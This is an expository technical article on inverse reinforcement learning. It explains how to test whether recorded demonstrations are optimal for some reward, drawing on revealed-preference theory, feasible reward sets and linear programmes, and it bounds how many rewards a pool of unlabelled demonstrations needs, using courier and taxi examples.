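# Testing whether demonstrations are optimal for some reward, and bounding how many rewards they need

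## Demonstrations, rewards and what it means for one to explain the other

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from recorded behaviour. It looks for a reward under which no other behaviour would have done better, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. Ng and Russell introduced the inverse problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and much of the later work assumed that all the behaviour in a dataset served a single reward. Real datasets often break that assumption. A log of deliveries or car journeys mixes people who wanted different things, usually with no record of what each person wanted. Before fitting a model to such a log, one can ask whether a single reward could explain all of it and, if not, how few rewards could.

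Economists have studied a close relative of the first question since Paul Samuelson's work in 1938. They ask whether a shopper's purchases, given the prices, could have maximised any utility function. They call the field revealed preference, and its central theorem gives an exact test that can be run on the raw data.

### Two routes to one customer

The usual setting for inverse reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability $p(s'|s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A policy gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and its return is the discounted sum of the rewards along it.

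A courier with one parcel starts at a depot and can head for a park or a bridge. The park route always takes three steps in total. The bridge is one step from the depot, and a courier there can try to cross or turn back to the depot. Each attempt to cross succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise the courier sits in traffic for that step and can try again at the next. Let $\gamma = 0.9$. Every step gives a reward of $-1$, and every step spent trying to cross gives a further $-w$, where $w$ measures the courier's dislike of traffic.

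The park route then has a return of $-(1+0.9+0.81)=-2.71$. For the bridge route, let $-c$ be the expected return of a courier who is at the bridge and trying to cross. The courier receives a reward of $-(1+w)$ now and, with probability 0.2, is in the same position one step later, so $c=(1+w)+0.9\times0.2\times c$, which gives $c=(1+w)/0.82$. With the first step included, the bridge route has an expected return of about $-2.10-1.10w$. A courier with $w=0$ should cross the bridge, and one with $w=2$ should drive through the park. The two routes have equal expected returns at $w\approx0.56$.

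The general form of this calculation is Bellman's equation, in which the value of a state is what the best action there yields now plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)V(s')\Big].$$

An action is optimal in a state if it attains this maximum.

Now suppose that the log contains the trajectories but not $w$. Similar problems arise in practice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes an application to Google Maps that estimated a route preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips. Travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, among other things.

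A demonstration is the recorded behaviour treated as one unit, for now a single trajectory. A reward *rationalises* a demonstration if the observed behaviour is optimal under that reward, that is, if every recorded action attains the maximum in Bellman's equation at the state where the courier took it. Luck does not affect this, because a courier who spent five steps on the bridge took the same action in each state as one who crossed at once, so the same rewards rationalise both. In the example, any $w$ from 0 to about 0.56 rationalises a bridge trajectory, and any larger $w$ rationalises a park trajectory. The boundary value, where the two routes tie, rationalises both. These ranges, each including the boundary, are the feasible reward sets of the two demonstrations.

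The first question, then, is whether some reward in a stated class rationalises a given demonstration. The second concerns pooled demonstrations $d_1,\dots,d_n$, put together without labels saying which reward each one served. Write $\mathcal R$ for the class of rewards. The minimum reward count is

$$K_{\min}=\min\{|S|: S\subseteq\mathcal R \text{ and each } d_i \text{ has some } r\in S \text{ that rationalises it}\}.$$

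If some demonstration has no rationalising reward in the class, then no set $S$ rationalises every demonstration and $K_{\min}$ is undefined. Otherwise, $K_{\min}$ lies between 1 and $n$.

Disagreement can also be accommodated without adding more rewards. Rawat and Rust point out that, except in special cases, only one action attains the maximum in a state, so a single reward cannot explain why different people in the same observed state choose differently. Econometricians respond by giving each action a random component of reward that the decision maker sees and the analyst does not. Under the usual version of this approach, every available action has positive probability whatever the reward, so the question becomes how likely a reward makes a trajectory, not whether it rationalises it. The definition of $K_{\min}$ above keeps the stricter notion, under which a reward either rationalises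 a trajectory or does not.

### Revealed preference

Suppose a shopper faces prices $p^t$ in period $t$ and buys the bundle $x^t$, a list of quantities of each good. The product $p^t\cdot x^t$ is what the bundle cost. Any bundle $y$ that cost no more at those prices was within reach, and the shopper passed it over. Economists then say that $x^t$ is directly revealed preferred to $y$:

$$p^t\cdot x^t\ge p^t\cdot y.$$

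If $y$ cost less, the revealed preference is strict, because the shopper could have bought $y$ and spent the change on more of everything.

A utility function rationalises the purchases if, in every period, no affordable bundle has higher utility than the one bought. This definition alone places no constraint on the purchases, because a constant utility function rationalises any of them, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) observe in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. Requiring utility to increase with quantity fixes this. A revealed preference for $x^t$ over $y$ then implies $U(x^t)\ge U(y)$, and a strict one implies $U(x^t)>U(y)$.

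The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out cycles of purchases in which each is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first. A shopper who maximises an increasing utility function must satisfy GARP, because such a cycle would imply that a bundle's utility is greater than itself.

Two purchases are enough to break the axiom. The following numbers are from Dziewulski and colleagues.

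| Period | Prices (good 1, good 2) | Bought | Spent | Cost of the other period's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | (1, 0) | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | (2, 3) | (0, 1) | 3 | 2 |

In each period the shopper bought only the more expensive good and could have bought the other period's bundle with money left over, so each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other. If the goods are divisible, no increasing utility function rationalises both choices.

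That consistent shoppers obey GARP is easy to see. Afriat proved the surprising half in 1967, namely that GARP is also sufficient. For any finite list of purchases, the following conditions are equivalent: the list satisfies GARP; some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalises it; and there exist numbers $u^t$ and strictly positive numbers $\lambda^t$, one of each per purchase, such that

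$$u^s\le u^t+\lambda^t\,p^t\cdot(x^s-x^t)\quad\text{for all } s,t.$$

These are Afriat's inequalities. One can read $u^t$ as the utility of purchase $t$ and $\lambda^t$ as the utility of an extra unit of money in period $t$. The utility of purchase $s$ can then exceed that of purchase $t$ by at most $\lambda^t$ times the extra cost of $s$ at period-$t$ prices.

In the table's example the inequalities are $u^2\le u^1-\lambda^1$ and $u^1\le u^2-\lambda^2$. Adding them gives $0\le-(\lambda^1+\lambda^2)$, which is impossible. Now raise the price of good 1 in period 2 from 2 to 4. The first period's bundle would have cost 4 in the second, more than the shopper spent, so the cycle disappears and the second inequality becomes $u^1\le u^2+\lambda^2$. The values $u^1=1$, $u^2=0$ and $\lambda^1=\lambda^2=1$ satisfy both. The theorem also shows how to build a utility function out of such a solution,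 by taking at each bundle the smallest of the upper limits that the purchases impose. For quantities $a$ and $b$ of the two goods this gives

$$U(a,b)=\min\{3a+2b-2,\;4a+3b-3\},$$

which has a value of 1 at the first bundle and 0 at the second, and exceeds neither value anywhere in the corresponding period's budget.

The test takes little computation. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, formulates it as a linear programme with $2N$ variables and $N^2$ constraints for $N$ purchases, or as a search for cycles that takes on the order of $N^3$ operations. It yields a set of utility functions, because any increasing transformation of a utility function ranks the bundles in the same way, and Krishnamurthy argues that a single point estimate is of little use for that reason. If an increasing utility function fits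 a finite list of purchases, so does one that is also continuous and concave, so no such list can refute continuity or concavity on its own. The number of goods also matters for counting, because comparing purchases in pairs is enough with two goods but not with more. With three or more goods, three purchases can be jointly inconsistent even though every two of them are consistent.

### Budget sets and environments

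In the table's example, the purchases violate GARP, yet $U(a,b)=a+b$ rationalises them if the two goods come only in whole units. With 3 to spend in period 1, the shopper could afford nothing, one unit of good 1, or one unit of good 2, and the last two give equal utility. If the goods were divisible, the shopper could have bought one and a half units of good 2, which gives higher utility. Prices and purchases are the same in both cases, so whether this utility function rationalises the purchases also depends on what else the shopper could have bought.

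Prices matter to the theory because they describe the alternatives. Dziewulski and colleagues report extensions that replace ordinary prices, first with non-linear price functions and then with arbitrary constraint sets, so that an observation is just a choice $x^t$ and the set $B^t$ it was chosen from. Krishnamurthy applies the theory to radar, also without ordinary prices. The analyst flies a drone whose manoeuvres act as prices, while the radar's allocation of effort acts as the purchase and a limit on its signal-to-noise ratio acts as the budget.

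An environment limits a demonstrator's options as a budget set limits a consumer's. Its transition probabilities determine where each policy leads, and so which outcomes are available. A policy's occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair, describes its outcome in full. Its feature expectations, the expected discounted sums of chosen features along its trajectories, give a shorter description. For the courier, the features are steps taken and steps spent in traffic. The feature expectations are about $(2.10,\,1.10)$ for the bridge policy and $(2.71,\,0)$ for the park policy, and the return is minus the first number minus $w$ times the second. These pairs correspond to a consumer's bundles, though of bads rather than goods, and the road network determines which of them the courier can have.

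Changing the environment plays the same role as changing the prices. Suppose roadworks cut the chance of crossing the bridge at each attempt from 0.8 to 0.5. The bridge policy now yields about $(2.64,\,1.64)$ and beats the park only if $w$ is below about 0.05. No single $w$ rationalises the choices of a courier who drove through the park before the roadworks, which requires $w\ge0.56$, and takes the bridge during them. Like the shopper in the table, this courier avoided traffic when there was little of it and accepted it when there was much.

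The correspondence is imperfect because returns are linear in the occupancy measure, whereas Afriat's utility functions may be curved. The absence of cycles is therefore necessary for a rationalising reward to exist, but not sufficient in general. The data also differ. In Krishnamurthy's comparison, the revealed-preference analyst probes the system, while classical inverse reinforcement learning passively observes behaviour, often in one fixed environment. This seriously limits a revealed-preference test. If all purchases are made at the same prices, GARP cannot fail, because a violation would require a cycle in which spending never rises, falls at least once and still returns to its starting level. With a single environment, any power a test has must come from restrictions on the reward.

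### What the count depends on

$K_{\min}$ depends on the pool, the class of rewards and the unit. To see the effect of the class, suppose the pool contains one bridge trajectory and one park trajectory, both from before the roadworks. If the class contains only $w=0$ and $w=2$, then $K_{\min}=2$. If $w$ may be any non-negative number, then $K_{\min}=1$ because of the tie at 0.56. If the class includes the reward that is zero everywhere, which *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) cites as an example of why the problem is ill-posed, then $K_{\min}=1$ for any pool.

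When the class of admissible utility functions is narrower, even a single observation can show that none of them explains the behaviour. In another example from Dziewulski and colleagues, a consumer buys claims that pay out in one of two equally likely states, at prices 2 and 1, and chooses one unit of the more expensive claim. One purchase cannot form a cycle with a strict step, so GARP holds. But the same money would have bought two units of the cheaper claim, which offers the same chance of a larger payment. No utility function that always ranks a larger payment above a smaller one at the same odds can therefore rationalise the choice.

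The unit that is assigned a reward matters as much. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) clusters whole trajectories. In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011), the demonstrations may come from one expert attempting a different task each time, or from different experts attempting the same task. The natural unit is the trajectory in the first case and the expert in the second. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) lets the intention switch within an episode, so the unit is a segment of a trajectory.

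For a fixed class, the number of rewards needed falls or stays the same as the unit given a reward shrinks from a person to a trajectory to a segment. This is because a reward that explains a person's behaviour also explains each of that person's trajectories, and actions that are optimal throughout a trajectory are optimal in any part of it. In the roadworks example, no single $w$ rationalises both of the courier's trajectories, but two values suffice if each trajectory is treated separately. If a courier instead drives to the bridge, turns back and then goes through the park, no $w$ rationalises even that single trajectory, because every step has negative reward and the detour wasted two steps. If the trajectory is split at the bridge, two values again suffice, one of at most 0.56 for the approach and one of at least 1.82 for the retreat. The courier may not really have had two motives,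 though, and may have turned back because of a queue that the recorded state leaves out.

Multi-intention inverse reinforcement learning fits several reward functions to a pool of unlabelled demonstrations and assigns each demonstration to one reward. Many of its methods require the number of rewards in advance. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) stress in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this number is often unknown and that a wrong choice risks misspecifying the model. A user therefore has reason to want a bound on the number before fitting the rewards.

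$K_{\min}$ gives a lower bound on that number. Mone and colleagues suppose that each trajectory comes from the optimal policy of one of $K^*$ behavioural modes, each with its own reward. If the class contains those rewards, together they rationalise the whole pool, so $K_{\min}\le K^*$. The gap can be wide because Mone and colleagues let a mode stand for a strategy as well as a task. Two couriers with the same goal and different habits may count as two modes, whereas one reward under which both habits are optimal counts once. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) also describes the aim of the field as finding a set of rewards to "rationalize" demonstrations of unlabelled intents, but its models are probabilistic, so the word has a looser meaning there than here.

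## Testing whether one reward makes observed behaviour optimal

Counting the rewards that demonstrations need depends on testing whether any reward in the class makes a given piece of behaviour optimal. If the analyst knows the demonstrator's whole policy and the environment's transition probabilities, the test is a system of linear inequalities in the unknown reward, and a standard solver can check whether they have a solution. A log of trajectories usually doesn't specify the whole policy. Some gaps are harmless, but others require solving many linear problems instead of one.

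### A policy known in every state

A taxi driver works from two ranks, one in town and one at the airport. Each hour, the driver either stays put or spends the hour driving to the other rank. The driver starts in town, drives to the airport and stays there from then on. The discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$. The rewards are $r_{TS}$ for staying in town, $r_{TD}$ for driving from town to the airport, $r_{AS}$ for staying at the airport and $r_{AD}$ for driving from the airport to town.

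In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Suppose that the reward depends only on the state, so that $R$ is a list with one entry per state, and label the actions so that $a_1$ is always the one the demonstrator takes. Let $P_a$ be the matrix whose rows contain the probabilities of moving from each state to every other under action $a$. The value of always taking $a_1$ satisfies $V=R+\gamma P_{a_1}V$, so $V=(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$. Since the reward for the current state is the same whatever the demonstrator does there, $a_1$ is optimal exactly when it leads, on average, to states worth at least as much as those the alternatives lead to. That means $P_{a_1}V\ge P_aV$ in every state, a step that Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives from Bellman's equation. Substituting for $V$ gives Ng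 and Russell's condition, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* presents it:

$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\succeq 0\quad\text{for every other action } a,$$

where $\succeq$ means that no entry is negative. In the taxi example, the driver's own action leads to the airport from either rank and the alternative leads to town. The values are $V_A=10R_A$ and $V_T=R_T+9R_A$, and both rows of the condition reduce to $R_A\ge R_T$. The behaviour is optimal exactly when an hour at the airport is worth at least as much as an hour in town.

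A similar test applies when the reward may also depend on the action. The advantage of an action is what the demonstrator would gain by taking it once and then returning to the usual policy. A reward is feasible if the actions the policy takes have zero advantage and all others have an advantage of zero or less. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this the implicit description of the feasible set. It can be used to check a candidate reward, but it does not generate the rewards that pass.

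### Penalties and shaping

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, studied the whole class of rewards compatible with an expert's behaviour, and Lindner and colleagues credit them with an explicit description of it. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a version with discounting. A reward makes $\pi$ optimal in every state if and only if there are numbers $V(s)$ and non-negative numbers $\zeta(s,a)$ such that

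$$r(s,a)=-\zeta(s,a)\,\mathbf 1\{\pi(a|s)=0\}+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)V(s').$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1\{\pi(a|s)=0\}$ equals 1 for actions that the policy never takes and 0 for the rest, so $\zeta$ penalises only the actions never taken. The penalty is how much the demonstrator would lose by taking such an action once.

The remaining terms add the value of the current state and subtract the discounted value of the next. In the discounted sum along a trajectory, each subtracted value cancels the next added one, leaving only $V(s_0)$, the value of the starting state. This sum is the same for every policy, so the terms cannot change which policy is best. Researchers call this kind of change to a reward "shaping". Only the penalties distinguish one policy from another, and if they are all zero, the reward is trivial.

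For the taxi driver, the four rewards are as follows.

| Place and action | Shaping term | Penalty | Shaping term if $V_T=9$, $V_A=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town, stay | $0.1V_T$ | $\zeta_{TS}$ | 0.9 |
| Town, drive | $V_T-0.9V_A$ | none | 0 |
| Airport, stay | $0.1V_A$ | none | 1 |
| Airport, drive | $V_A-0.9V_T$ | $\zeta_{AD}$ | 1.9 |

Penalties of 0.9 and 1.9 produce the simplest explanation, a reward of 1 for each hour spent waiting at the airport and 0 for anything else. If $\zeta_{AD}$ is only 0.1, the drive back to town earns a reward of 1.8, almost twice the reward for an hour of waiting, but the driver should still stay. The highest value achievable from town is 9, so driving there is worth $1.8+0.9\times9=9.9$, while staying is worth 10. A feasible reward can therefore give a rejected action a higher immediate reward than the chosen one.

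Eliminating $V_T$ and $V_A$ leaves two inequalities:

$$0.1\,r_{TD}+0.9\,r_{AS}\ge r_{TS},\qquad 1.9\,r_{AS}\ge 0.9\,r_{TD}+r_{AD}.$$

The gap between the two sides is $\zeta_{TS}$ in the first and $\zeta_{AD}$ in the second. With state-only rewards, both reduce to Ng and Russell's $R_A\ge R_T$.

The formula depends only on which actions the policy takes, not on how often it takes them. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that an optimal policy gives an action positive probability only if that action is optimal. A driver who tosses a coin every hour at both ranks leaves no untaken action for a reward to penalise, so only trivial rewards make the coin-tossing optimal.

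The formula also assumes that $\gamma$ is known. Xu and colleagues drop this assumption and count a reward as feasible if the policy is optimal for at least one discount factor, so the feasible set is the union of the feasible sets for each discount factor. Suppose staying in town has reward 1 and driving out has reward 0. The first inequality then requires $r_{AS}\ge1/\gamma$, so $r_{AS}$ must be at least about 1.11 for the patient driver above and at least 2 for a driver with $\gamma=0.5$.

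### The same test as a linear programme

For a large problem, one would rather not invert matrices or compare policies one by one. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, start from a standard pair of linear programmes instead. Let $\mu_0$ be the distribution of the starting state. The first programme looks for the smallest values that satisfy the Bellman inequalities:

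$$\min_v\;(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu_0(s)v(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v(s)\ge r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)v(s')\;\text{ for all } s,a.$$

Any $v$ that satisfies these inequalities is at least as large as the optimal value in every state, so it puts a ceiling on what a policy can earn. The dual programme searches over occupancy measures $d$, scaled so that their entries sum to 1:

$$\max_{d\ge0}\;\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)d(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a d(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\mu_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}p(s|s',a')d(s',a')\;\text{ for all } s.$$

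The constraint requires the time spent in each state to equal the flow into it. Its solutions are exactly the occupancy measures of policies.

The two programmes have the same optimal value. So the demonstrator's occupancy measure $d_e$ is optimal under $r$ if and only if some $v$ satisfies the Bellman inequalities and has zero duality gap:

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu_0(s)v(s)=\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)d_e(s,a).$$

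Under a reward of 1 for waiting at the airport, the driver's earnings equal the ceiling. The values $v_T=9$ and $v_A=10$ satisfy all four Bellman inequalities and give a ceiling of $0.1\times9=0.9$. The driver's occupancy measure puts 0.1 on driving out of town and 0.9 on waiting at the airport, so the driver also earns 0.9.

Because the reward enters both conditions linearly, an analyst who does not know $r$ can make $r$ and $v$ variables in a single programme, add any linear restrictions that define the class, and use a solver to look for a solution. The programme has one inequality for each state-action pair, plus the equation for the gap. Checking the demonstrator against every deterministic policy would take up to $|A|^{|S|}$ comparisons, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions.

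### The geometry

The occupancy measures form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Each corner is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy. In the taxi example, the polytope is a triangle.

| Policy from town | Town, stay | Town, drive | Airport, stay | Airport, drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in town | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive out and stay | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Drive back and forth | 0 | 0.526 | 0 | 0.474 |

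A reward acts as a direction in this space, and the best policy is the point of the triangle that lies furthest in that direction. The directions in which a given point lies furthest form its normal cone, so the feasible reward set is the normal cone of the polytope at the demonstrator's point:

$$N(d_e)=\Big\{r:\ \sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\big(d_e(s,a)-d(s,a)\big)\ge0\ \text{ for every occupancy measure } d\Big\}.$$

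An edge connects the corner for driving out and staying to each of the other two corners, and each edge gives one of the two inequalities above. The first compares driving out and staying with never leaving town, and the second compares it with shuttling back and forth.

The cone gets thinner as the behaviour mixes more policies. A driver who leaves town with probability 0.1 each hour and then stays at the airport corresponds to a point on the edge between two corners, so a feasible reward must make the policies at those corners equally good. For a point inside the triangle, the only feasible rewards are trivial ones that make every policy equally good. Kim and colleagues fix the scale by keeping only rewards in the cone that are non-negative and sum to 1, but this still allows a uniform reward.

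The explicit formula requires a policy to be optimal in every state, while the occupancy version requires only that it earn the highest return from the start. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) draw this distinction in *Offline Inverse RL*. Consider a driver who never leaves town but would stay at the airport if placed there. A reward of 1 for being in town and 0 elsewhere makes the driver's observed behaviour optimal, but the every-state definition excludes this reward because a driver at the airport should return to town. Lazzati and colleagues prove that earning the highest return requires optimal actions only in the states the demonstrator reaches, and that the two definitions coincide if the demonstrator reaches every state. The highest-return definition suits recorded behaviour better, since a log contains nothing about what the driver would do in places never visited.

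### Features, and proof that no reward fits

A single known policy never fails the test if the class contains every reward. As Lazzati and colleagues note, one can always pay 0 for the expert's actions and $-1$ for all others. A common restriction is that the reward be a weighted sum of known features, $r(s,a)=w\cdot\phi(s,a)$, which Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adopt for an expert who tries to maximise it "without necessarily succeeding". A policy's return is then $w\cdot\mu_\pi$, where $\mu_\pi$ is its vector of feature expectations, and the normal-cone condition becomes

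$$w\cdot(\mu_{\text{demo}}-\mu_\pi)\ge0\quad\text{for every policy } \pi.$$

Checking the deterministic policies is enough, because the feature expectations of all other policies are weighted averages of theirs. The number of deterministic policies still grows exponentially with the number of states, so in practice one replaces $r$ with $w\cdot\phi$ in the linear programme.

Suppose the weights must be non-negative and sum to 1, and the features are time spent waiting in town and time spent waiting at the airport, scaled like the occupancy measures. The driver who goes to the airport and stays has feature expectations $(0,\,0.9)$, and someone who never leaves town has $(1,\,0)$. The first driver's behaviour is optimal if $0.9w_2\ge w_1$, that is, if the airport's weight is at least about 0.53. No permitted weights make it optimal to shuttle back and forth forever, which gives feature expectations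 of $(0,0)$.

The solver can prove that no permitted weighting of the features makes the demonstrations optimal. When a linear programme has no solution, duality guarantees that some non-negative combination of its inequalities, together with its equations, adds up to a contradiction. Here the multipliers on the Bellman inequalities, suitably scaled, satisfy the flow constraints, so they are the occupancy measure of a policy. The multipliers must also cancel the weights, which forces this policy to have strictly more of every feature than the demonstrator had. Conversely, if a policy has more of every feature, every permitted weighting prefers it to the demonstrations. This better policy therefore certifies the inconsistency, and anyone can check it without solving the programme again.

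A policy that beats the observed behaviour under every reward in the class may have to randomise. Neither staying in town nor moving to the airport gives more of both features than shuttling does. But a driver who leaves town with probability 0.1 each hour and then stays at the airport has feature expectations of about $(0.474,\,0.474)$. Since the weights sum to 1, this policy earns about 0.474 under every reward in the class, while shuttling earns 0. A simple counterpart in revealed preference is a shopper who could have bought more of every good but did not.

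The same duality argument applies to any closed, bounded and convex class of rewards. If no reward in the class makes a known policy optimal, then a single alternative is better than that policy under every reward in the class. Finding such an alternative can also rule out every reward when these conditions don't hold. For example, the courier's detour to the bridge and back is worse than going straight through the park for every $w$, so no $w$ makes the detour optimal.

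The restrictions that allow the test to fail also make it more sensitive to errors in the transition probabilities. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli prove that a small change in the transition model changes the feasible set only slightly, provided the class contains all rewards between $-1$ and 1. They show that this can fail under three common restrictions: rewards that depend only on the state, rewards that stay the same at every time step, and rewards that make each rejected action worse by a fixed margin. In their state-only example, an action leads to one of two final states with probability $1/2+\epsilon/4$ in one model and $1/2-\epsilon/4$ in the other. However small $\epsilon$ is, the first model's feasible set contains a reward that differs by at least 1, in some state, from every reward in the second model's set. An analyst who estimates such a probability from data may therefore get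 the wrong set even from a large sample.

### When the log stops early

So far, we have assumed that the analyst knows the policy in every state it reaches. Trajectories provide the same information if the demonstrator's policy is deterministic and the trajectories cover all of those states. The feasible set is then defined by linear inequalities, so it is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two rewards that rationalise the behaviour also rationalises it. Actions in states the policy never reaches do not matter.

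Suppose instead that the log ends when the driver arrives at the airport. The driver may have planned to wait there or to take a passenger straight back. To judge whether leaving town was optimal, we need to know what the driver could have earned next, which depends on the best continuation under the same reward we are trying to find.

Suppose staying in town has reward 1 and driving out has reward 0, and let $x$ be the reward for an hour at the airport and $y$ the reward for driving back. If the driver would wait at the airport after leaving, then leaving town is optimal when $0.9x\ge1$, or $x\ge1.11$. If the driver would shuttle back and forth, it is optimal when $0.474y\ge1$, or $y\ge2.11$. The feasible set contains every pair $(x,\,y)$ that meets at least one of these conditions, so it is L-shaped and not convex. For example, $(1.2,\,0)$ and $(0,\,2.2)$ both make leaving town optimal,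 but their average, $(0.6,\,1.1)$, does not because it meets neither condition. One more hour of data would show which condition applies. If the driver waits, the feasible set becomes the convex region where $x\ge1.11$ and $1.9x\ge y$.

An exact test must require equality in the Bellman inequalities for the recorded actions and for some action in each unseen state that matters. With $u$ such states, trying every combination of actions can mean solving up to $|A|^u$ linear programmes. A weaker test keeps the inequalities for all states but requires equality only for the recorded action. It can wrongly accept a reward because nothing stops $v$ from being too large at the airport. With $x=y=0$, the values $v_A=12$ and $v_T=10.8$ satisfy every inequality and make the trip look optimal, although the airport offers nothing and its true value is 9, which a driver gains by going back to town. The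 weaker test never rejects a reward that rationalises the log, so if it finds no solution, the class contains no rationalising reward.

### Transitions that no one has tried

A log can also leave out how the environment works. If nobody in the data has taken an action in some state, more data of the same kind will not show where that action leads. Lazzati and colleagues address this with two datasets, one from the expert and one from a behavioural policy that may explore more widely. They prove that under partial coverage even unlimited data cannot identify the feasible set, so they bracket it between two other sets. The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that rationalise the expert's behaviour under every transition model consistent with the data, and the super-feasible set contains those that do so under at least one. These are the tightest subset and superset of the feasible set that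 one can learn from the same data.

The super-feasible set is a union over transition models, so it can fail to be convex for much the same reason as the L-shaped region. Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm IRLO checks individual candidate rewards rather than writing out either set. For each candidate, it computes in polynomial time the highest and lowest values that each action could have under any admissible model. A more cautious version, PIRLO, also allows for sampling error in the transitions that the data cover. With high probability, its inner set contains only feasible rewards and its outer set contains all of them. Testing membership in the exact versions of these sets would require solving a bilinear programme, which is hard in general, so PIRLO lets the values of the expert's action and the rival action come from different transition models. This widens the gap between the sets but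 keeps the guarantee. PIRLO then classifies each candidate reward as feasible, infeasible or undecided. Lazzati and colleagues tried this on highway driving data with a few interpretable rewards.

A lower bound on the number of rewards should use the outer set, because leaving out a feasible reward could make the demonstrations look more varied than they are. The inner set is also too restrictive if the only data come from the expert, because every reward in it must then give the expert's action at least as high an immediate reward as any other action in the same state. In the taxi example, if nobody has recorded what happens when a driver stays in town, one admissible model has staying lead to the airport as well. The two actions would then have the same future, and driving could be optimal only if $r_{TD}\ge r_{TS}$. This excludes the natural explanation that the driver gave up an hour's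 earnings in town for better ones later. Lazzati and colleagues show that knowing where a rejected action leads is enough to allow a higher immediate reward for it, unless it leads to the same places with the same probabilities as the expert's action.

### Degrees of compatibility

In a large state space, exact feasibility can depend on the expert's action in a single state. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) construct a one-step problem with $S$ states and two actions, where the reward is $\theta$ for the first action and 0 for the second, with $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1. An expert who always takes the first action is optimal for any $\theta$ from 0 to 1. If the expert takes the second action in one state, only $\theta=0$ makes the expert optimal. An analyst who has not seen the expert act in all $S$ states cannot tell these cases apart, so any method that reliably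 estimates the feasible set needs at least $S$ observations of the expert, even though the reward has only one unknown parameter. This makes the exact set unlearnable in practice when there are millions of states.

They propose to measure how far a reward is from rationalising the behaviour. The measure, which they call (non)compatibility, is the best achievable expected return under $r$ minus the demonstrator's:

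$$\overline{\mathcal C}(r)=J^*(r)-J^{\pi^E}(r).$$

The feasible set contains the rewards whose (non)compatibility is zero. If someone eats a muffin, a reward of 0.99 for the muffin and 1 for cake has a (non)compatibility of 0.01, while a reward of 0 for the muffin and 1 for cake has a (non)compatibility of 1. The feasible set excludes both rewards. In the one-step problem, if all starting states are equally likely, one odd action reduces the expert's expected reward by only $\theta/S$, so under this measure the anomaly matters less when the state space is large.

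The task is then to classify a reward by whether its (non)compatibility is below a given threshold. The threshold is a suboptimality tolerance, and a positive one enlarges the feasible set. Lazzati and colleagues propose an algorithm for this, CATY-IRL, which first explores the environment without using any reward. Given a candidate reward, it then estimates the best achievable return and subtracts the average return of the expert's trajectories. If transitions and rewards are both linear in known features, the amount of exploration needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states. A variant, CATY-OFF-IRL, works from a fixed dataset and uses robust versions of the measure to allow for partial coverage, but it handles only finite state and action spaces. Lazzati and colleagues leave the combination of fixed data and linear features to future work.

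Because a classifier tests one reward at a time, it can show that the class contains an acceptable reward by accepting one, but rejecting a thousand candidates does not show that the class contains none. To rule out the whole class, one can minimise the (non)compatibility over it. If the analyst knows the transitions and the demonstrator's occupancy measure, this is a convex problem for any convex class, because $J^*$ is a maximum of linear functions of $r$ and $J^{\pi^E}$ is linear. For the shuttling taxi driver, the minimum is 0.474 on the scale of the occupancy measures, which is also the return of the certificate policy. When returns are estimated, CATY-IRL guarantees with high probability that the error is at most $\epsilon$ for all rewards in the class at once. If the smallest estimate over the class exceeds $\epsilon$, then with that probability no reward in the class rationalises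 the behaviour exactly.

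## Why an unrestricted reward explains almost anything

Any constant reward, such as the zero reward, makes a demonstrator indifferent between all outcomes, so every policy is optimal. A reward class that contains one therefore has $K_{\min}=1$ for any data. More observations do not help, because a constant reward is consistent with any sequence of observations in any number of environments, as Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

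They therefore require an algorithm to recover the demonstrator's reward only if it is not constant, which excludes indifferent demonstrators. They also treat two rewards as the same if they differ only by a positive scale factor, an added constant, or both. For example, the rewards $(1,2,3,4)$ and $(0,\tfrac13,\tfrac23,1)$ lead to the same behaviour in every environment.

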